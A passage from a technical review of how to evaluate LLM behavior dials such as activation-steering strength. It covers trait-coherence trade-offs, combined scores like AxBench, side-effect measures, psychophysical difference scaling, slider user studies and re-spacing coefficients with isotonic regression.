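| 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 8B, accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| 70B, behavior | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 70B, accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Auto Steer changed behavior more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points on the smaller model and about 13 on the larger one. Accuracy varied widely between behaviors. On the 8B model, it was 61% when Auto Steer made answers concise, 32% when it made them funny and 25% when it made them educational. Prompting for the same behaviors caused no overall loss, so the loss probably came from the steering rather than from answering exam questions in a particular style.

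Coherence and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.30 on both models. The least coherent answers were right 30–35% of the time, not much better than guessing among four options, while the most coherent were right 70–90% of the time. But the correlation is too weak for one measure to replace the other. Part of the accuracy loss came from answers that lacked the required answer tag, which Sprejer and colleagues counted as wrong.

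Auto Steer chose its own strength, so these results cover one strength per behavior, not the dial's full range. A lower strength might have matched the prompt's effect with fewer side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* varies the strength of many steering methods on two Gemma models. It plots how strongly each method expressed a concept against the average of eleven side effects, including lost fluency, lower accuracy and more social bias. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects.

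That average can hide a large loss in one measure. Each side effect is a share of its measure's full range, so if one measure fell from perfect to zero and the other ten didn't change, the average would be only 0.09. Improvements can cancel losses too, and weak steering did improve some of the other measures. The damage also depended on the prompts. When the smaller model answered in four languages other than English, 11 of 13 methods lost more relevance than they did in English, although the concept usually appeared about as strongly. A coherence check therefore needs unfamiliar prompts as much as a trait check does.

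### Combining trait and coherence in one score

Researchers often want a single score that rises with the trait and falls as the text becomes less coherent. For example, an answer might score 80 for the trait and 40 for coherence.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (80 + 40) / 2 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 × 80 × 40 / (80 + 40) | 53 |
| Product | 80 × 40 / 100 | 32 |
| Cut-off at 50 | coherence is below 50 | 0 |

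The average is the most lenient method, giving 50 points to complete gibberish with a trait score of 100, whereas the other three give it 0. The product penalizes mediocre text heavily. An answer that scores 70 on both counts gets 49, although its average and harmonic mean are both 70. With a cut-off, all that matters about coherence is which side of the threshold it falls on, so the answer in the table would get 0 with a coherence of 49 and 80 with a coherence of 51.

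The best-known combined score for steering is a harmonic mean. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had a judge model give each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relating to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

or 0 if any of the three scores is 0. Only five results are possible: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. A reply that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing.

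This score suits its original purpose of finding the best strength for adding a concept to a reply and then comparing methods at that strength, but it is a poor test of a dial. The lowest setting of a warmth dial should produce little or no warmth, so it would score 0 on AxBench even when it works correctly.

The order of the calculation also matters. Suppose replies are scored on concept, instruction and fluency. Half are fluent and full of the concept but ignore the instruction (2, 0, 2), and the other half are fluent and follow the instruction but lack the concept (0, 2, 2). The average scores are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, even though the harmonic mean for each reply is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the safer order, computing the harmonic mean for each reply and then averaging the results.

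Later studies have revised parts of AxBench. *MAxBench* (2026) adds a fourth score for how much of a concept's range the outputs cover. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) keeps the formula but tells the judge not to penalize a reply that stops mid-sentence, since the researchers' own length limit causes this. Without that instruction, a dial that makes answers longer could seem to make them less fluent. *Steerable by Design* (2026) makes the most useful change for testing dials. It reports the concept score separately and combines only the instruction and fluency scores, to measure how much steering degrades the output.

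### A penalty can create a peak

Separate scores matter because any penalty for incoherence can make a rising trait curve peak and then fall. Izawa and colleagues also steered Qwen toward a defeatist personality they call "loser" and asked it what to tell a team after missing a deadline. The first two rows show their scores for five answers, and the other rows apply the four methods.

| Coefficient | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
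|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 53.8 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 94.9 | 95.8 |
| Coherence | 89.5 | 70.8 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 37.1 |
| Average | 72 | 80 | 74 | 74 | 66 |
| Harmonic mean | 67 | 79 | 71 | 68 | 53 |
| Product | 48 | 63 | 53 | 50 | 36 |
| Cut-off at 50 | 54 | 89 | 90 | 95 | 0 |

These are single answers, so they illustrate the arithmetic rather than the dial's typical behavior. The trait gets stronger at every step, but the average, the harmonic mean and the product all peak at 1.0. Someone who saw only one of those rows might think the defeatism fades above 1.0. The harmonic mean is nearly the same at 0 and 2.0, although the answer at 0 is mild and clear and the answer at 2.0 is intense and rambling.

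In AxBench, stronger steering made replies less relevant with every method. The concept score rose and then fell when Wu and colleagues steered earlier layers, but mostly kept rising when they steered later ones. A combined score could peak in either case.

A test report should therefore show the trait and coherence curves separately, and state the usable range and the coherence floor that defines it. For the five answers above, a floor of 50 gives a usable range of 0 to 2.0, over which the trait score goes from 54 to 95. With Jin and colleagues' floor of 75, only the unsteered answer would pass.

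Average coherence can stay above a floor even when many answers are broken. If 80% of answers score 90 and the rest score 15, the average is 75, which meets a floor of 75 even though one answer in five is nonsense. The share of answers below the floor is therefore worth reporting at every setting.

To compare dials, Izawa and colleagues take each coherence level from 80 upward, find the highest trait score that any setting achieves with at least that much coherence, and average those scores. For humor on Qwen, the average was 17.8 when they steered all the activations after one layer and 60.7 when they steered only three attention heads, which are small components within a layer. The usable range thus depends heavily on where the push is applied. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, similarly compare the loss of quality at equal levels of control, for models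 that refine all the words of a text in parallel. Both approaches allow a fair comparison of dials with different units, but neither shows whether the settings are in the right order.

### Leaving out the failed settings

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* leaves out every setting that raised perplexity by more than 50% and describes the steady rise over the remaining settings as "predictable linearity".

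Excluding settings above the perplexity limit makes sense for a product, since users should never see them, but the result then shows only that the trait rises with α below that limit. A plateau or decline is most likely above it, as Bas and Novak found for many behaviors. In the DLR study, dropping only the strongest joy setting would raise the rank correlation from 0.86 to 1.

A rise at every step isn't evidence of linearity either, since dial B in the first section showed one and still acted like a switch.

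Filtering by perplexity may also have removed the wrong settings, because perplexity tracked coherence poorly on Qwen. The personality study asked for answers of fewer than 15 words, which leaves little space for a text to become incoherent. The recycling answer at 1.5 made some sense in its opening lines before breaking down into repetition.

The 50% limit on perplexity is generous, and the study's main result used most of it. When the researchers steered three traits at once, perplexity rose 46%, from 9.95 to 14.54. The F1 score, a second measure of text quality, fell 23%, just inside its limit of 25%. Both results were near their limits because the researchers chose strengths that expressed the traits as fully as the limits allowed. With a perplexity limit of 40%, that combination would have failed.

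A simpler method, which combined separately trained vectors, raised perplexity to 27.16, and the paper describes the generated text as collapsing. Yet scores on the standard benchmarks TruthfulQA and HellaSwag fell by only one and two percentage points. Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores were similarly poor at revealing lost coherence.

A better plot would show every setting and mark the ones that failed. Exclusions matter more when they remove more of the data. Chang and colleagues also discarded refusals, endless loops and unrelated rewrites, but these made up at most 0.29% of outputs in any test.

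### Separating miscalibration from side effects

A text can remain perfectly coherent while a dial changes things nobody asked for. Chang and colleagues measure this by treating each attribute of a text as one dimension of a space, scaled from 0 to 1. A request is a movement from the original text to a target, and the rewritten text lands somewhere near it. The two kinds of error from the first section then have exact definitions:

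- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change.
- The side-effect score is the movement at right angles to the request, divided by the total distance the text moved.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and a user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The rewrite has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. It falls 0.1 short of the requested change of 0.4, so its miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. It moved 0.3 in each dimension, a total distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so its side-effect score is the unrequested change in formality divided by that distance, or 0.3/0.42 = 0.71.

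That is close to 0.718, the best model's median when each model had only one attempt per request. Even that model typically changed the text about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested way.

The dial in this study was the wording of the prompt, which asked for a text to be, for example, "slightly" more formal, more formal or "much" more formal. The researchers grouped the results into matching bands so that vague wording wouldn't count against the models. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but their side effects hardly improved. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8B version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70B version.

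One cause is that the models treat some attributes as linked. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked for a harder text with no mention of formality, it usually made the text more formal too. The median total error was 0.404 for requests to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 for requests to move them in opposite directions.

More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration on the 8B model, but side effects remained severe. Generating four rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target lowered the median side-effect score to 0.673. Generating more rewrites helped little, since each doubling reduced the median total error by at most 0.031.

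Chang and colleagues then trained the 8B model with rewards based on these measures, in a simpler test that covered only difficulty and formality. The measures are averages, and lower values are better.

| | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Reward for low miscalibration only | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for few side effects only | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Reward for low total error | 0.294 | 0.160 |

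Rewarding either part alone made the other worse. The untrained model's low side-effect score is also misleading, because the model copied 13% of the texts unchanged, which avoids side effects but makes none of the requested change. A side-effect score, like a smoothness score, therefore needs to be reported alongside a measure of how far the requested trait moved.

The same calculation works for steering vectors if all the traits have scores on a common scale. The DLR study had no targets, so its miscalibration is undefined, but its human ratings give a side-effect score. At a coefficient of 0.25, the disgust dial raised disgust by 3.81 points and anger by 1.98, lowered joy by 2.22, and changed fear and sadness by less than a point each, for a side-effect score of 0.65. The anger dial's score is 0.81, mostly because it also raised disgust and caused a similar drop in joy.

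These figures depend on which traits the tester includes. A disgusted text is naturally less joyful, so the drop in joy may not be a side effect. Excluding joy lowers the scores to 0.52 for disgust and 0.73 for anger. The tester should decide what counts as a side effect before seeing the results. The tester should also measure traits other than related emotions, such as accuracy and relevance, because the score can't reflect losses that aren't measured.

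## Testing whether equal steps feel equal to users

The measures of evenness in the earlier sections assume that one point represents the same difference everywhere on the scoring scale. If readers feel that a rise from 4 to 5 is twice as large as a rise from 1 to 2, a dial whose ratings rise by one point per setting is uneven.

The disgust ratings from the DLR study show how much this can matter. The next table shows the steps recalculated under three assumptions about how felt strength relates to the average rating on the study's 0-to-7 scale.

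| Felt strength grows with | Largest step as a share of the total rise | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of the rating | 29% | 0.76 |
| The rating itself | 32% | 0.83 |
| The square of the rating | 45% | 1.05 |

The order of the settings is the same in every row, and the step from a coefficient of 0.25 to 0.30 never exceeds 3% of the total. Only the relative sizes of the larger steps change much across rows, so ratings are better evidence about reversals and dead zones than about even spacing.

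Researchers disagree about whether the points on a rating scale are evenly spaced. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* (Reisenzein and Junge, 2024) reviews this dispute for people's ratings of their own feelings. Most emotion researchers analyze these ratings as if the points were evenly spaced, while critics trust only their order, and hardly anyone has tested which side is right. People are also known to avoid the ends of the scale, and their ratings depend on what else they are rating. A rater who sees mostly mild texts may spread them over more of the scale, so adding a few weak settings to a sweep could change how far apart the settings appear.

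### Four older answers from psychophysics

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how perceived strength depends on a physical stimulus, have faced this problem since the 19th century. In a test of a behavior dial, the coefficient takes the place of the stimulus.

The oldest approach uses the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that people can reliably detect. Ernst Weber found that this difference is roughly a constant proportion of the starting value. Someone who can only just tell 100 grams from 102 needs about 20 extra grams to notice a change at 1,000. Gustav Fechner then assumed that all just-noticeable differences feel equally large, and added them up. If both men were right, felt strength grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so every doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of felt strength.

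A tester could count just-noticeable differences along a dial by raising the coefficient until readers pick the warmer text 75% of the time, then repeating from there. This works even if the steps aren't a constant proportion of the coefficient, as Weber's law would predict, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be. But using the count to judge whether steps feel equal relies on Fechner's assumption that equally detectable changes feel equally large, which isn't always true. The assumption may be reasonable for some stimuli. Shooner and Mullen (2022), in *Linking perceived to physical contrast*, compared the detection of small changes in image contrast with judgments of large ones, and the two methods gave curves of similar shape.

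In the 1920s, Louis Thurstone used people's inconsistency as the unit of measurement. His law of comparative judgment assumes that the perceived strength of an item varies a little each time someone judges it. In its simplest form,

P(b seems stronger than a) = Φ((ψ_b − ψ_a)/s)

where ψ is an item's average perceived strength, s is the spread of the difference and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If people pick b 69% of the time, the items are half a unit of s apart, and at 84% they are one unit apart. The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure with a slightly different curve, so both measure how reliably people can tell two texts apart.

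Both models have trouble estimating a distance when all observers make the same choice, as they usually will when comparing the two ends of a good dial. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) shows that when there are only a few observers and they all agree, very different distances could explain the result. A tester therefore has to estimate the total distance between the ends from many small gaps between settings.

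S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers to how strong a stimulus felt, a method called magnitude estimation. With text, a reader might be told that the first passage has a warmth of 10, and then give 20 to a passage that seems twice as warm. Stevens concluded that felt strength grows as a power of the stimulus's intensity.

Magnitude estimates often disagree with ratings of the same stimuli. For loudness and brightness, the ratings typically rise more slowly toward the top. In an extreme case for text, five outputs could have ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 but magnitude estimates of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. The dial would be even by the ratings, but each step would be twice as large as the last by the magnitude estimates.

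Reisenzein and Junge consider it highly questionable to trust the magnitude estimates because the tester asks for ratios. The estimates depend on context too, and some participants have difficulty learning the task. If the two methods disagreed, that would show that the dial's apparent spacing depends on how the tester asked, but not which answer is right.

### Asking which difference is larger

Difference scaling fits the question about dials better because people compare the steps themselves. *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* describes an early experiment in which observers divided a range of grays into two intervals that looked equal. The modern version is maximum likelihood difference scaling, which Maloney and Yang introduced in 2003. Observers see two pairs of stimuli and say which pair differs more, without assigning any numbers.

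The method looks for the perceived strengths that best explain the answers. For settings a < b and c < d, it assumes that

P(pair a,b seems to differ more than pair c,d) = Φ([(ψ_b − ψ_a) − (ψ_d − ψ_c)]/σ)

where σ is the noise in people's judgments. If the two differences are equal, the answers split 50–50.

To use this method with text, the tester shows a reader four answers to the same prompt, each from a different setting. The answers appear as two pairs in random order, with their settings hidden, and the tester asks, "Which pair differs more in warmth?" A dial with five settings has five possible sets of four. In this invented example, readers judged each set many times.

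| Lower pair | Upper pair | Readers who said the lower pair differs more | Lower difference minus upper difference, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 73% | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 and 5 | 82% | 0.9 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 5 | 62% | 0.3 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 96% | 1.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 73% | 0.6 |

The last column shows the value at which Φ equals the observed percentage. If A, B, C and D are the sizes of the dial's four steps, the first row gives A − C = 0.6 and the third gives A − (C + D) = 0.3, so D is 0.3. The second row gives A − D = 0.9, so A is 1.2 and C is 0.6. The last row then gives B = 0.9.

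The fourth row serves as a check. It should equal A + B − D = 1.8, and it does. With real data the rows would not agree exactly, so a program would find the values that best fit all of them. Knoblauch and Maloney, in *MLDS*, provide a free R package that does this and tests whether an observer's answers are consistent with a single scale. The fit can get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best, as *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) warns, so it is worth running it from several starting points.

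The steps of 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 add up to 3. On a scale from 0 to 100, this puts the five settings at 0, 40, 70, 90 and 100, while an even dial would have them at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The first step is four times as large as the last. Ratings of the same texts could still have risen by exactly one point per setting if, for example, readers used the top of the rating scale too generously.

These estimates need a lot of data. The last step is only 0.3, and with 100 independent judgments per row, its standard error would be about 0.18 if the tester used only the first and third rows, or about 0.16 with all five.

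Some evidence suggests that difference scaling works for emotion. Reisenzein and Junge used it to measure the intensity of people's feelings, and report that it was much more precise than ratings and appeared to meet the conditions for equal units. But their participants judged their own feelings, and judging how much warmth a text expresses could be easier or harder.

### What changes when the stimuli are texts

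Reading a text takes much longer than looking at an image. A dial with seven settings has 35 possible sets of four settings, so 30 judgments of each set make 1,050 trials. If each text has 150 words, a trial takes about two and a half minutes to read, for a total of about 44 hours. Outputs of 40 or 50 words would cut the total to a third or less.

The tester can also use three texts instead of four, for example from settings 1, 2 and 3, and ask the reader whether the middle one differs more from the first or from the last. In an even quicker test, modeled on the early experiment with grays, the tester shows the texts from both ends of the dial and asks which of the texts in between is halfway. On the invented dial above, the halfway point of 50 is about a third of the way from setting 2 to setting 3, so many readers would choose setting 2, although the middle of the dial is setting 3. This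 test won't reveal the full curve, but it can detect a large imbalance between the two halves.

A second complication is that a model's answers vary even at one setting, whereas a gray patch is always the same. The tester should draw a new text for each trial and use many prompts, so that the results don't depend on a few particular texts.

Using new texts solves that problem, but any two texts differ a little even if they came from the same setting. Suppose warmth varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 10 points at every setting. The table shows how far apart in warmth two randomly drawn texts would be on average, ignoring which one is warmer.

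| True step between two settings | 0 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between one text from each | 11 | 14 | 21 |

Asking readers "Which pair differs more?" would make an uneven dial seem more even than it is, because they would count random differences and reversals as steps. For example, a dead zone would look about four-fifths as large as a real 10-point step.

The simplest safeguard is to include pairs of texts from the same setting. If readers judge a text from setting 3 and one from setting 4 to be further apart than two texts from setting 3 only half the time, the step from 3 to 4 is probably a dead zone. The tester can also ask about direction, as in "In which pair is the right-hand text warmer by more?", and swap some of the pairs so that the higher setting is not always on the right. Showing three texts from each setting side by side would also reduce the random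 variation, but readers would have three times as much to read.

The method has its own assumptions as well, and text can break most of them:

- **Constant noise.** If the texts become more varied at high settings, readers will disagree more about them. The answers will move toward 50%, and the steps will seem more alike than they are.
- **A single dimension.** Warmer answers may also be longer or less coherent. Readers who only hear "Which pair differs more?" may judge those changes instead, so the question has to name the trait.
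- **The right order.** The standard method assumes that perceived strength rises with every setting. A tester should look for reversals first, using ordinary comparisons of two texts.
- **Differences that add up.** The perceived difference between settings 1 and 3 should equal the two smaller steps combined. Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, modify the method for cases where a large difference seems smaller than the sum of its parts.

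Small changes in the wording of the question could matter too. In *Criterion effects in maximum likelihood difference scaling*, Shi and Eskew (2023) compared asking which pair is more different with asking which is more similar, and concluded that the two are not always opposites. A tester should use the same question throughout the study.

Categories may also make equal steps feel unequal. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* questions whether people use one scale for both small and large differences between colors. Readers may similarly sort texts into categories, such as polite and affectionate. A step that crosses from one category to the other might feel larger than a step of the same size within a category, even if no judge model's score showed a jump.

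A scale that runs from 0 to 100 for every prompt can't show whether the dial affects some prompts more than others. The dial might change a condolence note a lot and a tax answer barely at all, yet both would start at 0 and end at 100. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling method to measure inter content scale* (2022) extends the method to put different contents on a common scale. For text, a reader might compare two condolence notes from settings 2 and 3 with two tax answers from the same settings, and say which pair differs more in warmth.

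### An image slider built for even steps

The closest direct evidence comes from image editing. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues define an even slider in terms of a perceptual distance D, a number for how different two images look. If s is the slider's position from 0 to 1, they require that

D(original, image at s) = s × D(original, full edit)

At a setting of 0.3, for example, the image's distance from the original should be 30% of the distance between the original and the full edit. Its distances from the original and from the full edit must also add up to that total. This rules out an image that changes by the right amount but in an irrelevant way.

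The definition is only as good as its distance measure, D, for which Serrano-Lozano and colleagues use DreamSim. This model was trained on human judgments of which of two images is closer to a third. Those judgments don't include how much closer, so DreamSim's distances might put images in the right order with the wrong spacing, as ratings might.

They tested this with 15 annotators and 15 scenes. Each scene had four versions of an edit, such as "make it winter", from subtle to very strong. The annotators saw the original and two edited versions and chose the one that had changed more. The researchers turned 538 of these choices into a Bradley–Terry scale for each scene and compared it with several automatic measures of image distance. DreamSim had the highest linear correlation, at 0.86, followed closely by a much larger model called TPIPS. Counting differences between pixels reached 0.74,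 and comparing the images' colors reached 0.51.

This is good evidence that DreamSim measures visible change better than pixel differences do, but weaker evidence that it has equal units. The seven unevenly spaced points on the earlier S-curve had a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line, so the units could still be very uneven with a correlation of 0.86. The human scale came from about 36 choices per scene, and it measures how often people agreed on which change was larger, not how much larger it looked. Difference scaling would have been a more direct test.

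In a separate study, 25 observers compared UniSlider with six other slider methods. In each of 881 comparisons, they saw two sliders for the same edit, without knowing which method had produced each, and answered "Which one spreads the change more evenly?" They also said which was better overall. The table compares their answers about evenness with the automatic unevenness measure from the earlier sections, which is calculated from DreamSim distances between neighboring images. Edit success, from 0 to 1, is a model's estimate of whether the full edit worked.

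| Slider | Unevenness by DreamSim | Chosen as more even | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniSlider | 0.65 | 83% | 0.80 |
| FlowSlider | 0.68 | 27% | 0.32 |
| VeloEdit | 1.00 | 62% | 0.47 |
| DiffusionSteering | 1.05 | 44% | 0.71 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | 1.15 | 47% | 0.43 |
| SliderEdit | 1.20 | 36% | 0.44 |
| Firefly Tune | 1.38 | 52% | 0.67 |

People clearly preferred UniSlider's spacing, but for the other sliders their choices disagreed with the DreamSim scores. FlowSlider scored nearly as even as UniSlider, yet people chose it least often. Firefly Tune had the worst score but came third with people. Across the seven sliders, the rank correlation between DreamSim scores and people's choices is only 0.21. With TPIPS, which played no part in building UniSlider, it is 0.46. Seven sliders are too few for a precise figure, but neither result suggests that automatic measures can replace asking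 users.

FlowSlider's low edit success may explain part of this, since observers may not rate small, regular steps as even if the image barely changes. General preference probably also affected the ratings, since the scores for evenness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.92. People may prefer even sliders, or they may call a slider even because they like it. Either way, the study only compared sliders with one another, so it did not test whether UniSlider's own steps look equal.

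Serrano-Lozano and colleagues acknowledge that their slider's steps are even as measured by DreamSim rather than as judged by people. In one of their examples, a slider is supposed to inflate a ball. The second image is correctly spaced by DreamSim's measure because a white patch on the ball has turned red, but the ball is still flat, so a person would see a dead zone.

This problem is worse for text, because a measure of how much two texts differ overall would count length, topic and word choice along with warmth. A tester needs a measure of how much they differ in the trait alone, and would have to check it against human judgments of differences, as Serrano-Lozano and colleagues did for images.

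Two other advantages of the image slider don't carry over easily to text. Each image edit starts from the same original and uses the same random noise, so the images form a continuous series. A language model can be given the same random seed at each setting, but one different word early in the answer may change much of what follows. People can also take in 11 images at a glance, but reading 11 versions of an email takes several minutes, and they may have forgotten the first by the end.

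### What user studies of text sliders measured

Three recent studies gave people working sliders for text. None of them reports a test of whether equal movements of the slider felt equal.

In the DimSteer study, Mallavarapu and Gu varied the coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5 times the size of the activations. They chose this range after trying coefficients from −3 to 3 and reading the outputs for fluency and relevance. They chose the layer by having a judge model compare texts from the two ends of the range, so that check did not cover the values in between.

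The 16 participants found the sliders much less mentally demanding than writing prompts, with a median rating of 2 out of 7 for sliders and 5 for prompts. They also agreed that the text changed as expected, but they could have meant the direction of the change, the amount or both. They could have agreed even if a slider made an email slightly more formal at most steps and much more formal at one. They also waited about 15 seconds on average for each new version, which makes it hard to compare the size of one step with the next.

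*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward et al., 2025) tested sliders for preferences such as budget against luxury with 14 people. The researchers mapped the slider's range, −100 to 100, onto the range of coefficients that left the text intact. They then used a text-similarity model to compare each answer with Yelp reviews of cheap and expensive businesses. In real conversations, the slider's position correlated with this measure at 0.54. That is evidence that the slider moves answers in the intended direction, but nobody checked whether equal differences in similarity look equal to readers.

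One participant said the slider's number was hard to interpret because the chatbot and the user might understand a preference differently. A range of −100 to 100 encourages people to read 50 as halfway to the maximum, but the study gives no evidence that it was.

Bo and colleagues also tried an interface without a slider. Users chose between two answers written at different coefficients, and the system moved the coefficients closer to the preferred answer, often by averaging the two. Participants could find a setting they liked without interpreting a number, and one compared the process to an eye test. But uneven spacing can still make a choice uninformative. If most of the change happens near one end, averaging two coefficients can produce text almost identical to one of the two answers. For one participant, the system settled on −75, close to the budget end, and the participant then had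 to ask repeatedly for more luxurious gifts.

The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing amounts. Its 12 participants tried to match target texts, but raters scored each preference only as met or not met, so a text could pass at several slider positions. The participants' comments are more informative. One participant used ordinary prompts to shorten a text by half, but the model cut it to 20%, and the participant could only try to correct this with more adverbs. Another had to "test the maximum first" on sliders for complex traits such as "professional", because the levels in between meant little until the limits were clear.

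People who don't know a slider's scale would likely develop that habit, and it would make sense even if the scale were perfectly uniform. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing example texts at both ends. This would help users learn the range, but they would still have to guess how the change is spread across it. The participants made 659 adjustments to 277 sliders, and records like these could help find uneven stretches. If people often overshoot and turn back at the same place, there may be a jump there.

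A study of this kind could include a direct test with little extra work. After the main task, each participant could see the texts from both ends of a slider and then set it to produce a text halfway between them. If a seven-point slider feels even, the answers should center on level 4. Repeating the task between levels 1 and 4, and between 4 and 7, would check each half separately. With only 12 to 16 participants the result would be rough, but it should still reveal a slider where most of the change happens in one or two steps.

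## Re-spacing the dial and testing it again

A dial with uneven steps doesn't always need a new steering vector. The tester can keep the vector and change only the coefficient behind each setting, placing more settings where the response curve is steep and fewer where it is flat. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit a curve that never falls to the average scores from a sweep.
2. Find the highest coefficient that keeps the text above a coherence floor.
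3. Choose evenly spaced target intensities up to that point.
4. Read the coefficient for each target off the curve.
5. Generate texts at those coefficients on new prompts, and score them with a different judge.

Re-spacing the dial only changes averages. If turning the dial up reduces the behavior on a particular prompt, it will still do so after re-spacing, and a dial that acts like a switch will still have no intermediate levels.

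### Fitting a curve that never falls

In the ratings Diallo and colleagues collected, disgust rises at every step, but anger falls twice. The raw anger curve passes through 1.8 three times, so reading off a coefficient for that rating would be ambiguous. Isotonic regression, which *Stories in Space* used to correct its probe, removes the ambiguity by averaging neighboring ratings that are in the wrong order.

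| Coefficient | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger rating | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.97 | 1.63 | 2.34 | 2.95 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| After pooling | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 2.34 | 2.95 | 3.23 | 3.23 |

Pooling one pair sometimes creates a new reversal. If the rating at 0.05 had been 1.90, the pooled value of 1.80 would have been lower than it, so all three points would have become 1.83.

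Jin and colleagues use this method for their persona dial. They draw straight lines between the fitted points and choose the smallest strength at which the curve reaches the requested score. For anger, a target of 1.80 gives a coefficient of 0.10, but a target of 1.81 gives 0.151. The fit has turned a dip that could easily be chance into a dead zone, which this small change in the target skips entirely. Isotonic regression is prone to overfitting when there is little calibration data, according to *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026). A tester who needs a level near 1.8 should generate more texts at 0.10 and 0.15 before relying on the fit.

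### Setting the ceiling

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a strength in two stages. The first is to find the largest coefficient before the output clearly degenerates, such as when it uses only a few tokens. The second is to search below it for the strongest effect that keeps lost quality within a limit. That limit can also set the top of a dial.

If the minimum average comprehensibility is 4.5 out of 7, the highest tested coefficient that passes is 0.25 for disgust and 0.30 for anger and fear. This difference is one reason Diallo and colleagues advise calibrating each emotion separately. The minimum also rules out anger's last setting, where comprehensibility fell from 5.00 to 4.10. The tester should then repeat the fit without that setting, since broken text may have caused the drop in anger. The anger curve then ends at 3.36 instead of 3.23.

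The choice of floor can matter more than the spacing. With a floor of 5, the disgust dial would have to stop at 0.15 and would lose two-thirds of its range. About half of that loss would occur because the texts at 0.20 averaged 4.97, only 0.03 points below the floor.

A setting that only just passes may also fail the next test. At 0.25, the disgust texts averaged 4.66 for comprehensibility, about one standard error above the floor. Jin and colleagues chose the strongest setting that kept average coherence at 75 or more on ten calibration questions. On ten new questions, coherence stayed above that floor for all three main traits on Gemma, but for only two on Qwen and one on Llama. Choosing the strongest setting that passes tends to favor settings that passed by luck. A safer rule is to require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above the floor.

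### Five even levels of disgust

Between coefficients of 0 and 0.25, the average disgust rating rises from 0.75 to 4.54. Five even levels are therefore (4.54 − 0.75)/4 = 0.95 points apart. The second target is 1.70, which lies between the ratings at 0.10 (1.32) and 0.15 (1.98), so its coefficient is

0.10 + 0.05 × (1.70 − 1.32)/(1.98 − 1.32) = 0.129

The next table compares the re-spaced dial with one that has equal coefficient steps. Unmeasured values are linear interpolations between the measured ratings.

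| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target disgust | 0.75 | 1.70 | 2.65 | 3.59 | 4.54 |
| Re-spaced coefficient | 0 | 0.129 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.25 |
| Equal coefficient steps | 0 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Disgust with equal coefficient steps | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.65 | 2.90 | 4.54 |

With equal coefficient steps, the first step adds only 0.17 points of disgust and the last adds 1.64, about ten times as much. The unevenness is 0.58. Re-spacing should reduce it to 0 by making the first step cover more than half of the coefficient range.

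Re-spacing makes the text harder to understand, because comprehensibility starts to fall where the disgust curve is steep. Expected comprehensibility is 5.3 at level 3 and 4.9 at level 4, compared with 5.8 and 5.2 for equal coefficient steps. The text at these levels is harder to follow mainly because it expresses more disgust.

The even steps are also only a prediction, since the study included no texts at 0.129, 0.177 or 0.214. They are even in rating points, but may not feel even to readers. If the tester has a difference scale, the same calculation works there. For example, the invented dial in the previous section had perceived strengths of 0, 40, 70, 90 and 100 at settings 1 to 5, so five levels that feel even would fall at old settings 1, 1.6, 2.3, 3.3 and 5.

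### How many levels readers can tell apart

With enough texts per setting, a tester could calibrate 20 levels of disgust whose averages all differ. But a user who asks for one text might not notice the difference between neighboring levels, because texts from the same setting also vary.

If the intensity of single texts follows a normal curve with standard deviation s at every setting, and two levels are a distance d apart, the chance that a text from the higher level really is the stronger one is

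Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The table applies this to neighboring levels on the 3.79-point disgust range.

| Spread between texts, s | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
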